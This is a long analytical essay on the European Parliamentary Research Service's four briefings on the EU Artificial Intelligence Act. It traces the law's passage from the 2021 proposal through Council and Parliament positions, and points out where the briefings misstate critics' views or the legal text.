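# The European Parliamentary Research Service Briefings on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act

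## What the briefings are and how an EU law is made

*Artificial intelligence act* is a briefing on the European Union's law of that name, which sets rules for artificial intelligence (AI) systems according to the risk they pose. Tambiama Madiega, an analyst at the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's research department, wrote it for members of the European Parliament and revised it three times as the bill moved towards adoption. The four editions appeared between November 2021 and September 2024 and share the document number PE 698.792. The first three are twelve pages long and the last is thirteen.

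The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Belgian Foreign Ministry, in *How does EU legislation come about*, defines a regulation as a binding law that applies throughout the EU, and a directive as a binding goal that countries reach through their own laws. Because the AI Act is a regulation, no national parliament would redraft it after the EU adopted it, so members who wanted different wording had to get it during the procedure that Madiega was tracking.

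*Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021) introduced the proposal when Parliament had barely begun to examine it. Later versions under the same title continued the account to the opening of negotiations with the national governments (Madiega, June 2023), the eve of the final vote in Parliament (Madiega, March 2024) and the finished law (Madiega, September 2024). A box on each front page lists the members in charge of the bill and, until the procedure ended, the next step.

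| Edition | Stage of the law | Next step expected |
|---|---|---|
| First, November 2021 | Commission proposal under early examination in Parliament and Council | Publication of draft report |
| Second, June 2023 | Council and Parliament each have a negotiating position | Trilogue negotiations |
| Third, March 2024 | Provisional agreement between Council and Parliament | Final first-reading vote in plenary |
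| Fourth, September 2024 | In force since 1 August 2024 | None ("Procedure completed") |

The first two editions came out nineteen months apart. In that time the Council settled its position and Parliament put a second committee in joint charge of the bill, but no edition covered either event until June 2023. For the months between editions, the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) has an online tracker called the Legislative Train Schedule, which EPRS's *Tracking legislation in progress* describes as updated every month. Madiega also wrote the tracker's page on the AI Act.

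Each edition replaced the one before, so the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* page now offers only the fourth. Copies of the first three survive on other sites. Madiega's post of 18 November 2021 on the EPRS blog still has its original date, but its text was updated on 2 September 2024, so old references to it now lead to rules for general-purpose AI models that nobody had drafted in 2021. The older editions also contain material that Madiega later cut, such as the account of Parliament's amendments, which shrank from more than a page in June 2023 to half a sentence in September 2024.

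### The research service and its readers

Parliament established the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) in November 2013, according to the Research Data Alliance. *About EPRS* gives its mission as "independent, objective and authoritative analysis" for members, their staff and, where appropriate, parliamentary committees. Madiega worked in its Members' Research Service, one of four directorates in the European Parliament's *DG for Parliamentary Research Services*. The other three run the library, impact assessment and foresight, and resources. EPRS answers questions from individual members and publishes papers for all of them, nearly 1,000 a year by its own count. According to librarians at the University of Leicester, these include two-page "At a glance" notes, briefings of up to 12 pages and in-depth analyses of up to 36.

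A briefing is much shorter than the bill, so a member can read it on the way to a meeting. It leaves some of the more detailed analysis to others. For the Commission's assessment of what the AI Act would cost and achieve, Madiega refers readers to a separate EPRS appraisal by Hubert Dalli, published in July 2021.

EPRS prints the same disclaimer on the last page of each of the four editions. It describes the document as "background material" for members and staff, makes the author solely responsible for the content, and states that no opinion in it should be taken as Parliament's official position. This fits a little oddly with the promise of authoritative analysis, but it lets an analyst report harsh criticism of a bill that members are still debating without committing Parliament to a view. The briefings are not completely detached from Parliament, however. In all four editions, Madiega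 introduces Parliament's resolutions on AI with the phrase "Leading the EU-level debate", but does not give the Council similar praise, although it had also called for common rules.

### The template

The briefing belongs to a series, "EU Legislation in Progress", whose format predates the AI Act. In *Legislation in progress*, a post on the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) blog, Ferguson (2015) explained that every substantial proposal for an EU law routinely gets an analysis at every stage. One analyst follows the bill, keeps in touch with the staff of the committee handling it, and revises the briefing so that each edition is "an accurate snapshot of the latest situation". The EPRS still describes the series in much the same words in *EU Legislation in Progress*.

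Because the format is fixed, a member who has read one of these briefings knows where to look in the next. The first edition on the AI Act follows this format closely. A one-paragraph overview and the procedural box fill the front page. An introduction explains why the EU wanted to regulate AI and compares its approach with those of other countries and international bodies. Madiega then sets out what Parliament and the Council had asked for before the proposal existed (their "starting positions") and how the Commission prepared its text. The longest part, "The changes the proposal would bring", covers the bill's definitions, risk categories and enforcement.

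The briefing then presents other people's opinions. Short entries record whether the EU's two advisory committees and the national parliaments have responded. "Stakeholder views" covers companies, trade associations, consumer groups and civil rights organisations, and "Academic and other views" covers mostly legal scholars. Madiega cautions in a note that the stakeholder section is meant to give "a flavour of the debate" and does not claim to be exhaustive. The briefing describes no method for choosing which groups to include, so the number of organisations on one side of a question does not measure how much support that side had.

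The "Legislative process" section comes near the end and changes most from one edition to the next. In 2021 it is two short paragraphs. In 2023 it gives the competing positions of Council and Parliament, followed by a new box on the latest issues in the policy debate. By March 2024 it contains a summary of the whole agreed law, and Madiega has moved the starting positions into the introduction to make room. In the fourth edition that summary has its own heading, "Final text".

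Madiega carried the sections on opinion from edition to edition with some cuts, and in March 2024 put most of their verbs into the past tense. A member reading the fourth edition meets several pages of objections to the Commission's 2021 draft before reaching the law that Parliament and Council passed. The past tense is the main sign that the text has changed since those objections were made. Ferguson had also promised that the cycle would close with an analysis of the plenary vote, but the AI Act's cycle does not. The fourth edition gives the month in which Parliament adopted the law but no vote count.

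### From proposal to law

The AI Act went through the ordinary legislative procedure, the EU's standard way of making law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the national governments sit, have equal standing in this procedure. According to Parliament, it applies to 85 policy areas. The Council's *Ordinary legislative procedure* describes three steps: the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law; Parliament and the Council each examine the text and may amend it; and the law passes if they agree on the same wording. There can be up to three rounds of examination, called "readings".

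The Commission sent its proposal for the AI Act to Parliament and the Council on 21 April 2021. National parliaments had until 2 September to object on grounds of subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves. The Portuguese parliament, the Polish Senate, the German Bundesrat and both houses of the Czech parliament sent contributions. The two advisory committees gave non-binding opinions. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society, adopted its opinion on 22 September 2021. The European Committee of the Regions represents local and regional government. Madiega's 2024 editions date its opinion to 2022, but Madiega's tracker page gives December 2021.

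In the Council, the government holding the six-month presidency steers the talks among member states. Portugal circulated a first progress report in June 2021, and the Council adopted its common position in December 2022. (The front-page overview of the June 2023 edition mistakenly gives December 2021, but the body has the right year.) A Council position reached at this stage is usually called a "general approach", and it shows Parliament what the governments want before formal voting starts.

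*The Ordinary Legislative Procedure* explains that the parliamentary committee responsible for a subject appoints a rapporteur, a member who drafts Parliament's report on the bill and speaks for Parliament on it. Other political groups name shadow rapporteurs to follow the work and argue for their group's position. In November 2021 the AI Act was provisionally assigned to the Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection, and its rapporteur was Brando Benifei, an Italian from the Socialists and Democrats group. By June 2023 that committee shared the lead with the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, had joined Benifei as co-rapporteur. Sharing the lead gave members who deal with policing and fundamental rights a formal role in the bill, and police use of facial recognition was among the questions that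 Madiega called most contentious. Three further committees (legal affairs, industry, and culture) had a say over parts of the text.

The full Parliament, or plenary, adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, with 499 members in favour, 28 against and 93 abstaining. The trilogue could then begin. These are closed negotiations in which Parliament and Council try to agree on one text, with the Commission taking part. The negotiators met in June, July, September, October and December 2023 and reached a provisional agreement on 9 December.

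Most EU laws now take this route. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) reports that 89% of laws in the 2014–2019 parliamentary term passed at first reading, the highest share ever, and 86% in the 2019–2024 term. Supporters of trilogues usually cite their speed, while critics object to their secrecy. Early practice gave the critics grounds. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that Parliament's negotiating team did not at first include the shadow rapporteurs and had no duty to report back to the committees. For the AI Act, Madiega gives the months of the meetings and the result, and calls the negotiations "protracted", but includes almost nothing on who conceded what.

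A provisional agreement is not yet law, because Parliament and the Council must still adopt it. The governments' permanent representatives in Brussels, who prepare the Council's decisions, endorsed the text first. Parliament's two lead committees followed on 13 February 2024, by 71 votes to 8 with 7 abstentions. The third edition calls the next step the "final first-reading vote in plenary". Parliament had already voted in June 2023, but that vote only set its negotiating position and left the first reading open. In the plenary vote, Parliament closed the first reading by adopting the text agreed in the trilogue, which the Council could then accept unchanged. Madiega's third edition went onto the EPRS blog on 11 March 2024, two days before that vote. It could still help members decide how to vote, but the time for shaping the text had largely passed.

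Parliament adopted the AI Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council approved it on 21 May. The two institutions signed it on 13 June, and it appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette of laws, on 12 July. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024) explains that an EU law enters into force by default on the twentieth day after publication, which for the AI Act was 1 August. It distinguishes this from the date of application, when the duties in a law begin to have legal effect. The AI Act has several dates of application, spread over three years.

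### The author and the successors

Besides the four editions, Madiega wrote companion papers for EPRS on single problems in the bill: facial recognition in 2021 (with Hendrik Mildebrath), regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments for new systems) in 2022, and general-purpose AI and then the watermarking of AI-generated content in 2023. *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023), a short note by Madiega for members about to vote, appeared just before the June 2023 plenary. The second edition of the briefing came out after the vote, reporting the result and giving members a paper to use in the negotiations that followed.

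Other analysts have since taken over the subject. In June 2025, *AI Act implementation timeline* (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025) set out when the different parts of the law would start to apply, and estimated that it would need at least three years to come fully into effect. Maria Niestadt wrote the 2026 briefing on the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the AI Act and postponed some of its deadlines. The "EU Legislation in Progress" series follows a bill only until it becomes law, so Madiega's fourth edition still has the timetable of September 2024, and the Omnibus has its own entry, to which EPRS refers readers in a short 2026 note.

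## The first edition, November 2021: the Commission's proposal and its critics

The first edition explains the Commission's proposal and then reports what companies, campaigners and legal scholars thought of it. The explanation is accurate apart from a few details. The summaries of the scholars' views are less reliable, and one summary misstates whom the critics wanted to protect.

### A product-safety law for software

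Most of the AI Act follows the EU's model for product safety. Madiega traces it to the "new legislative framework", a package of rules from 2008 for goods such as toys and medical devices. Under these rules a manufacturer must check that a product meets the legal requirements before selling it, a step called conformity assessment. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product and can sell it throughout the EU. For some products an independent certification firm, known as a notified body, must approve the assessment. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), contrast this with medicines, which a public authority assesses before anyone can sell them.

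The legal requirements are broad, so European standards bodies write harmonised standards that fill in the technical detail. Toy law, for example, has one standard for trampolines and another for children's chemistry sets. A company that follows the relevant standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities start by assuming its product meets the law. In 2021 the standards for AI did not yet exist.

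Every EU law needs a basis in the treaties, and the Commission based this one on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 114 allows laws that keep the single market working. Article 16 concerns personal data, and the Commission relied on it only for the rules on biometric identification, such as recognising people by their faces. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* justifies the use of Article 114 on the grounds that some member states were already considering their own AI rules, which would have split the market. Ebers, Hoch and colleagues (2021), in *The European Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, doubted that this argument could support the whole text. They asked how banning certain systems used by public authorities would remove a barrier to trade. Madiega mentions both articles but not this objection.

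The draft defined an AI system as software that was developed with techniques listed in Annex I and could generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches. The Commission could add techniques to the list without proposing a new law.

The rules would apply to any provider selling in the EU, wherever it was based, and to users in the EU. They would also apply to providers and users abroad if the system's output was used in the EU, so a company could not avoid them by running its software elsewhere and sending only the results to Europe. Systems for exclusively military purposes would be exempt.

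Edwards (2022) explains in *The EU AI Act* that the draft used "user" in an unusual sense, to mean the organisation that deploys a system, such as an employer with an automated hiring system. The draft had no term for the people a system is used on, such as job applicants.

### Four levels of risk

The Commission sorted AI systems into four levels and gave each level different duties. At the top, it would ban four practices:

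- manipulating people with harmful "subliminal techniques";
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of specific groups;
- social scoring by public authorities or on their behalf;
- "real-time" remote biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions.

Police could still use live facial recognition to look for missing children and other victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in offences covered by the European Arrest Warrant. Madiega's description of the vulnerable groups mentions only physical or mental disability, but the draft also covered age. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote one of the Commission's examples, a talking doll that encourages a child to do dangerous things.

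The proposal allowed high-risk systems only if they first met certain requirements. A system was high-risk if it was a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covered, such as a lift or a medical device. It was also high-risk if it served a listed purpose in one of eight areas: biometric identification and categorisation; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential services and benefits; law enforcement; migration and border control; and justice and democratic processes.

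Madiega's account of both routes is slightly too broad. Madiega includes cars and aviation among the products and states that the new rules would apply to all high-risk systems. According to the European Commission, the AI Act would not apply directly to those two sectors, but their own rules would later take the Act's requirements into account. Madiega also writes that the Commission could update the eight areas "as necessary". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain more precisely that it could add new uses within an area, but not a new area.

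Limited-risk systems would face only transparency requirements. People would have to be told when they were talking to a chatbot, when a system was reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric features, or when a video was a deepfake. All other systems, such as spam filters and video games (Edwards's examples), would face no new obligations, though the Commission wanted to encourage voluntary codes of conduct.

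The risk level depended on the use as well as the technology. Facial recognition is the clearest example, and Madiega covers it in a separate box. The ban covered police scanning a crowd in real time. Identifying people at a border or in a school was high-risk. Software that used faces only to sort people into categories needed little more than a notice.

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that already police product safety, would enforce the rules. They could demand a system's source code and order it off the market. Fines for banned practices and for breaches of the data quality rules could reach €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, with lower limits for other breaches.

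### A CV-screening tool under the proposal

Suppose a software company trains a program on past hiring decisions to rank job applications, and sells it to employers. The program counts as an AI system because it uses machine learning, which is listed in Annex I, and produces recommendations. None of the four bans is likely to apply. The ban on social scoring covers only public authorities, although Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought it might apply to a public employer that scored applicants on their social media posts.

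The tool is high-risk, however, because employment is one of the eight areas. Edwards gives "CV triage software" as an example. The company must therefore manage the tool's risks throughout its life, use relevant and representative training data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. The tool must also be accurate and secure.

The company then does the assessment itself, without a notified body. It checks its quality management system, its documentation and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale against either the law or a harmonised standard. If the company concludes that it complies, it registers the tool in a public EU database, adds the CE mark and can start selling.

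An employer who buys the tool is the "user" and has to follow the instructions, watch for problems and report them. An applicant whom the tool wrongly ranks last gets no rights from the AI Act, though data protection and discrimination law might still help.

### Disputes over the definition

Madiega kept these 2021 reactions in the later editions and never added stakeholder views on the final text, so any mistake in the original account could mislead readers for years.

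Industry groups thought the definition of AI was too broad. The Big Data Value Association, an industry-led body, complained that it would cover even the simplest search, sorting and routing algorithms. AmCham, the American chamber of commerce in the EU, wanted a definition limited to high-risk applications. The consumer organisation BEUC instead wanted basic obligations, such as fairness and transparency, for all AI systems. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, wanted the rules to depend on a system's impact rather than its technology.

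Madiega contrasts two academic responses to the definition. Ebers and colleagues found it too broad, while Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (2021), found it unclear and wanted to widen the law. The two papers are closer than this contrast suggests, because both describe the definition as covering nearly all software, though they disagree about what should follow.

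Ebers and colleagues accepted a wide definition of AI for the bans, because it matters little to a victim of manipulation whether the system used machine learning or simple logic. They objected to applying it to the requirements for high-risk systems, because the Commission had designed these around problems typical of machine learning, such as opacity and dependence on data. Smuha and colleagues replied in effect that a simple program can do as much harm as a complicated one when a police force uses it. They considered covering either all software in the high-risk areas or only machine learning, and rejected the narrower option as worse for fundamental rights. The briefing says they proposed the wider option, but they recommended only to "consider" it and wrote that they were not proposing a concrete solution.

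Edwards called the argument over breadth "fairly academic", because the serious duties applied only to a short list of high-risk uses. This is a good answer to the Big Data Value Association, whose sorting algorithms would mostly have had no obligations. But it does not address another problem, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius raised. When an EU law fully harmonises a field, member states can no longer add stricter rules of their own. If that field covered all AI systems, the AI Act could stop governments from regulating the many systems on which it imposed no duties. Existing national rules, such as French transparency requirements for public-sector algorithms, might also no longer apply. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the proposal might deregulate more than it regulated, and Ebers and colleagues also found its effect on national law unclear. Madiega omits this criticism,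 although it was arguably the most important one for legislators to settle.

### Enforcement and standards

Several critics distrusted self-assessment. According to Madiega, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that providers can "arbitrarily classify" most high-risk systems as following the rules. "Arbitrarily" is Madiega's word; Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote that most providers could declare conformity without any outside check. Biometric identification is the only listed area where Madiega states that a notified body would be needed. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius added that this requirement would lapse once harmonised standards existed, which the Commission hoped would happen before the law applied, so notified bodies created for the AI Act might never have had any work.

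Ebers and colleagues wanted the Commission to explore independent checks for at least some high-risk systems. They cited 400,000 defective breast implants that the certification company TÜV Rheinland had passed as safe. But TÜV Rheinland was itself an outside certifier, so the example shows that the CE system can fail, but not that an outside check would fix it. Smuha and colleagues made a more convincing case for choosing systems by context. They suggested independent assessment where there is a large imbalance of power, as in policing and migration, or where the method has little scientific basis, as in emotion recognition.

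The briefing's clearest error is about who lacked a way to complain. Madiega writes that the draft imposed obligations on users of AI systems but gave "them" no mechanism for complaint or judicial redress, and attributes this to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius. Their paper's criticism is that "affected communities" had no such mechanism. In the CV case, the rejected applicant lacks a remedy. The employer is the user, and according to the paper those with obligations under the draft could challenge a regulator's decisions. Madiega correctly reports the same criticism from Ebers and colleagues one sentence earlier, so a careful reader could work out what was meant.

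Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that complaints by individuals had pushed reluctant regulators to act under data protection law, and that the AI Act would create no such pressure. The Commission expected enforcement to need between one and 25 extra full-time staff at member-state level, an estimate they called "dangerously optimistic".

Critics also worried about the role of standards bodies. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, would probably write the harmonised standards, and most companies would follow those instead of interpreting the law themselves. Madiega reports the objection of Ebers and colleagues that this gave private bodies too much power, with little democratic oversight and no way to challenge a standard in court. They wanted legislators to decide the basic questions, such as which forms of algorithmic discrimination to prohibit, and leave the technical detail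 to the standards. Madiega could have added Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's point, directly relevant to members, that Parliament had no binding veto over these standards.

### The €31 billion estimate

The briefing cites an estimate from the Center for Data Innovation's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Madiega describes the Center as representing large online platforms. In the accompanying press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller put the compliance cost for a small or medium-sized firm using a high-risk system at up to €400,000.

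Madiega adds that experts at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and other economists challenged the estimates, but gives neither their reasons nor a rival figure. It would have helped the members to know where the estimates came from. In its reply of 24 September 2021, CEPS (2021) pointed out that the Center had based them on a study that CEPS had carried out, with two consultancies, for the Commission's impact assessment. CEPS was therefore disputing how the Center had used data it had helped produce, rather than offering a second, independent measurement.

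Such a total also depends heavily on how many companies will use high-risk AI. The Center for Data Innovation started from the Commission's target for 75% of European businesses to use AI by the end of the decade, which it thought could mean a tenfold increase. The target was a political goal and therefore a weak basis for predicting costs.

### General-purpose AI

The Commission's draft was based on the assumption that a provider knew what its system was for. That assumption holds for a CV-screening tool, but not for a model that can write a poem, summarise a contract or rank applicants, depending on what a customer requests.

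The briefing says little about AI models and components that other companies build on. The European Enterprises Alliance, a business group, observed that third parties might use companies' general-purpose programming interfaces (which let other firms' software call on a model) or open-source models in high-risk ways. The Big Data Value Association asked how the law would treat pre-trained components from other manufacturers. Both remarks appear in the middle of longer paragraphs about other things, and Madiega's own account of the proposal doesn't mention the subject.

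Two academic papers in the briefing's source list contained more on general-use AI systems. Ebers and colleagues gave these systems their own heading and urged the Commission to clarify who was responsible for them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius discussed GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating model, by name. They warned that a customer who adapted such a model could legally become a provider and have to carry out a conformity assessment without enough expertise. An employer that built its own CV-screening tool on GPT-3 would have been in this position.

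## The second edition, June 2023: the positions of Council and Parliament

The first edition mentions general-purpose AI only in passing. In the second, both institutions' positions address it, and it is the main subject of a new box on the policy debate. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in the nineteen months between the two editions, but national governments had taken up the issue of general-purpose AI before that release.

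### The Council's position and ChatGPT

On 17 May 2022, member states were discussing a French presidency draft on general-purpose systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Czech presidency's late September version left it to the Commission to set the detailed obligations. These provisions then stayed the same until the Council adopted its position, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*.

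The Council drafted its rules for general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The member states' ambassadors had unanimously approved the final draft on 18 November, and ministers formally adopted it on 6 December.

The overview of the June 2023 edition misdates the Council's position to December 2021, a year before the meeting recorded in the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022). A member who read only the overview would think the Council had adopted its position a year before ChatGPT was released.

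Parliament was slower than the Council. Its rapporteurs presented a draft report in April 2022, and the lead committees planned to vote in the first quarter of 2023. They voted in May, by 84 to 7 with 12 abstentions. The European Parliament's press release on the result, *AI Act*, announced "tailor-made regimes" for general-purpose AI and foundation models. Members had several months after ChatGPT's release to change their text.

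### The March 2023 note

During those months Madiega wrote members a two-page note on the technology, *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (2023), which divides AI into two categories. Narrow AI performs specific tasks, such as recognising speech, after training on labelled data. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) covers machines designed to perform many kinds of task, think abstractly and adapt to new situations. Madiega classes general-purpose AI as a "new wave" of AGI. Developers train these models on broad, unlabelled data, and other companies adapt them to particular jobs with little extra training.

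This definition is awkward for a legislator because it refers to abstract thought, which is a much stronger claim than the law needed and which neither the Council nor Parliament included in a definition. Madiega also treats "general purpose AI" and "foundation models" as two names for one thing. Parliament soon defined them separately, the first as a finished system and the second as the model inside it, and this became the main difference between its rules and the Council's.

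The note lists many risks of large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. They can discriminate, use toxic language, expose personal data, give false information and make disinformation campaigns more effective. People may overestimate them and use them unsafely. Madiega reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, still produced convincing but subtly false text and had become better at giving illicit advice. Training on material scraped from the internet raised questions of privacy and copyright, and nobody had settled who would be liable for damage. The note also mentions effects on jobs and the danger of leaving the technology to a few companies and governments. It doesn't rank the risks by likelihood or severity, so it gave members little help in deciding which ones the AI Act should deal with.

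It is more useful on the legal problem. Scientists had warned that sorting systems by their intended purpose, as the Commission's draft did, would create a loophole: the law would regulate specific uses but not the model underneath. Madiega summarises four academic proposals:

- Helberger and Diakopoulos suggested a separate risk category for general-purpose AI, with its own obligations and a system for monitoring systemic risk like the one in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.
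- Hacker, Engel and Mauer preferred to concentrate on specific high-risk applications, with duties on transparency, risk management and non-discrimination, and to extend the Digital Services Act's content moderation rules to these models.
- Küspert, Moës and Dunlop wanted rules that would last, which meant allowing for complicated supply chains, open-source release and different business models.
- Engler and Renda proposed voluntary commitments for model providers, clearer responsibilities along the supply chain, and discouraging access to general-purpose models through programming interfaces for high-risk uses.

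The disagreement is about whom to regulate. A company that adapts a model knows what it will be used for but often cannot inspect or retrain it, while the original developer can do both but does not know every use. Madiega recommends none of the four proposals and tells members only that the Council had proposed that general-purpose AI "should be considered", although by then the Council had adopted a chapter on it.

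### The texts side by side

The first trilogue was due on the evening of 14 June 2023, the day of Parliament's vote, according to *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Members therefore received the second edition after negotiations had begun.

Madiega gives the Council's position five bullet points and Parliament's more than a page. Members about to negotiate with the governments might have preferred more even coverage. This is the only edition that sets out both positions in any detail. In 2024, Madiega cut each to a sentence or less.

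| Issue | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Software built with listed techniques, including statistics | Systems using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches | Machine-based systems with some autonomy, whatever the technique |
| Social scoring | Banned for public authorities | Banned for everyone | Banned for everyone |
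| Live biometric identification in public places | Banned for police, with exceptions | Banned for police, with wider exceptions | Banned for everyone |
| Systems in the listed high-risk areas | High-risk | High-risk unless the output is merely accessory to a decision | High-risk if they pose a significant risk |
| General-purpose AI | No specific rules | High-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later | Duties on foundation models, in the law itself |
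| EU-level body | AI Board | Stronger AI Board | Independent AI Office |

Madiega correctly reports that the Council narrowed the definition of AI. The Council wanted to separate AI from "more classical software systems", according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). It deleted the annex of techniques, which included statistical approaches. Under its definition, a system had to infer how to reach its objectives to count as AI.

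Parliament removed techniques from the definition and followed the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Madiega mentions the OECD but does not say whether Parliament's definition was wider or narrower than the Council's. Judging by its wording, it was wider. Parliament did write that AI differs from simpler software in its learning, reasoning or modelling capabilities, but only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law without creating duties. Companies worried that the Act would cover their sorting algorithms therefore had more to gain from the Council's text.

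Madiega leaves out two changes of vocabulary that answered a criticism of the Commission's draft. Parliament's amendments, as published in the Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), replaced "user" with "deployer" and added a definition of "affected person", which covers people such as the rejected job applicant, for whom the 2021 draft had no word.

### Prohibitions

The second edition credits the Council with extending the ban on social scoring to private actors. Parliament made the same change by deleting the words "by public authorities or on their behalf", but Madiega doesn't mention it. A member comparing the two lists would have expected the institutions to disagree on this point, though they already agreed.

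Madiega's summary of the Council's changes on live biometric identification is more accurate than the Council's own. According to the Council of the EU's press release, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), the new text only "clarifies" when police may use it. Madiega writes that the Council added cases, and the legal text shows that it did. The Commission would have allowed live identification to prevent a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to life or physical safety. The Council removed "imminent" and added threats to health and critical infrastructure. It also let police look for people suspected or convicted of further offences carrying a maximum sentence of at least five years under national law.

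The Council of the EU also narrowed the definition of "real-time", which may have mattered as much. The Commission had counted short delays as "real-time" so that police could not avoid the ban by waiting briefly before running a search. The Council limited the term to identification that happens "instantaneously or near instantaneously". Madiega does not mention the change.

Parliament, by contrast, deleted all the exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification in public places and extended the ban beyond the police. Its text would also let police search recorded footage from such places only with a judge's prior authorisation and only in connection with a specific serious crime that had already happened.

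Madiega's description of this as a ban on "biometric identification systems in the EU" is too broad. The amendments concern identification at a distance in publicly accessible spaces, and they exclude systems that only verify a person's claimed identity, such as biometric phone unlocking.

Parliament added four more bans:

- sorting people by sensitive characteristics, such as ethnicity or religion, on the basis of biometric data;
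- predicting offences by profiling people or from their location or past behaviour;
- inferring emotions in policing, border management, workplaces and education;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping.

Madiega reports all four, with a small error in the last. The briefing says it covered "biometric data from social media or CCTV footage", but Parliament had adopted a ban on scraping facial images from the internet or CCTV, which would also cover photographs on a company website or in a newspaper archive. The briefing's wording matches Parliament's official summary of the earlier committee report, and Madiega may not have updated it after the plenary vote.

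### The high-risk test

The Commission treated every system with a use on its high-risk list as high-risk. Parliament and the Council both wanted fewer systems in that category, but they disagreed about the method. Parliament required that a listed system also pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Council excluded a listed system if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. Madiega reports Parliament's condition but omits the Council's exclusion.

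The CV-screening tool illustrates the difference. Under the Council's text, the company could argue that the tool's ranking was accessory because a recruiter made the final choice. That argument would be hard to defend if recruiters read only the top twenty applications. The Commission would have had a year after the law entered into force to specify which outputs counted as accessory.

Under Parliament's text, the company would have to send the national authority a reasoned notification that its tool posed no significant risk. The authority would have three months to object. A company that misclassified its tool and began selling it before that deadline would face a fine. The briefing does not mention this procedure, which partly answered the critics of self-assessment because an authority would see the company's reasoning.

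Madiega's next sentence makes the test more confusing by suggesting that any system posing a risk to people or the environment would count as high-risk. In the adopted amendments, harm was a condition for systems already on the list and did not bring other systems onto it. Environmental harm counted only for critical infrastructure.

Both institutions also edited the list of high-risk uses. The Council removed three police and border uses, including the detection of deepfakes by law enforcement, and added life and health insurance and critical digital infrastructure. The briefing omits these changes. It correctly reports that Parliament added systems for influencing voters and the recommender systems of very large social media platforms. Parliament's official summary of the plenary vote gives a longer list, which also includes insurance, digital infrastructure and software that monitors students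 for cheating.

Finally, Parliament wanted to require deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. Madiega describes this duty as applying to anyone deploying a high-risk system, but Parliament limited it to systems on the list of high-risk uses and exempted those for critical infrastructure. A hospital using an AI medical device would therefore not have needed an assessment if the device was high-risk only as a product.

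The duty would have required an employer with the CV tool to describe who might be affected, identify risks to vulnerable groups and plan how to reduce them. Without such a plan, the employer could not have used the tool. Larger employers would also have had to notify the authority and give bodies such as equality organisations six weeks to comment. Separate amendments would have required employers to inform the people the tool was used on and to consult workers' representatives before introducing it at work.

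### General-purpose AI

The Council wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might end up in a high-risk use. These systems would have had to meet the requirements for high-risk AI, but only after the Commission had adapted those requirements through implementing acts. Implementing acts are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under the supervision of member states, without a vote in Parliament. The Council wrote that this method would let the governments "keep the final say". The Commission would have had up to 18 months after the law entered into force to adopt the acts.

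Madiega lists the implementing acts and the new provisions on general-purpose AI as separate bullet points, although they belong to the same chapter. The briefing also omits a large exception that let providers avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, if they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. The provider of a popular chatbot would have had difficulty showing this, but the exception gave companies an obvious first argument against having to comply.

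Parliament put its rules for foundation models directly into the law and applied them to the model itself, whatever its eventual use. It defined a foundation model as one trained on "broad data at scale", designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Madiega calls Parliament's approach "layered".

All providers of foundation models would have the basic duties. Before release, they would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks they could not remove. They would also have to check their data for bias, test the model, involve independent experts in evaluating it, and register it in an EU database. Madiega overstates the duty in writing that they would have to "ensure robust protection" of these interests, since Parliament accepted that some risks would remain.

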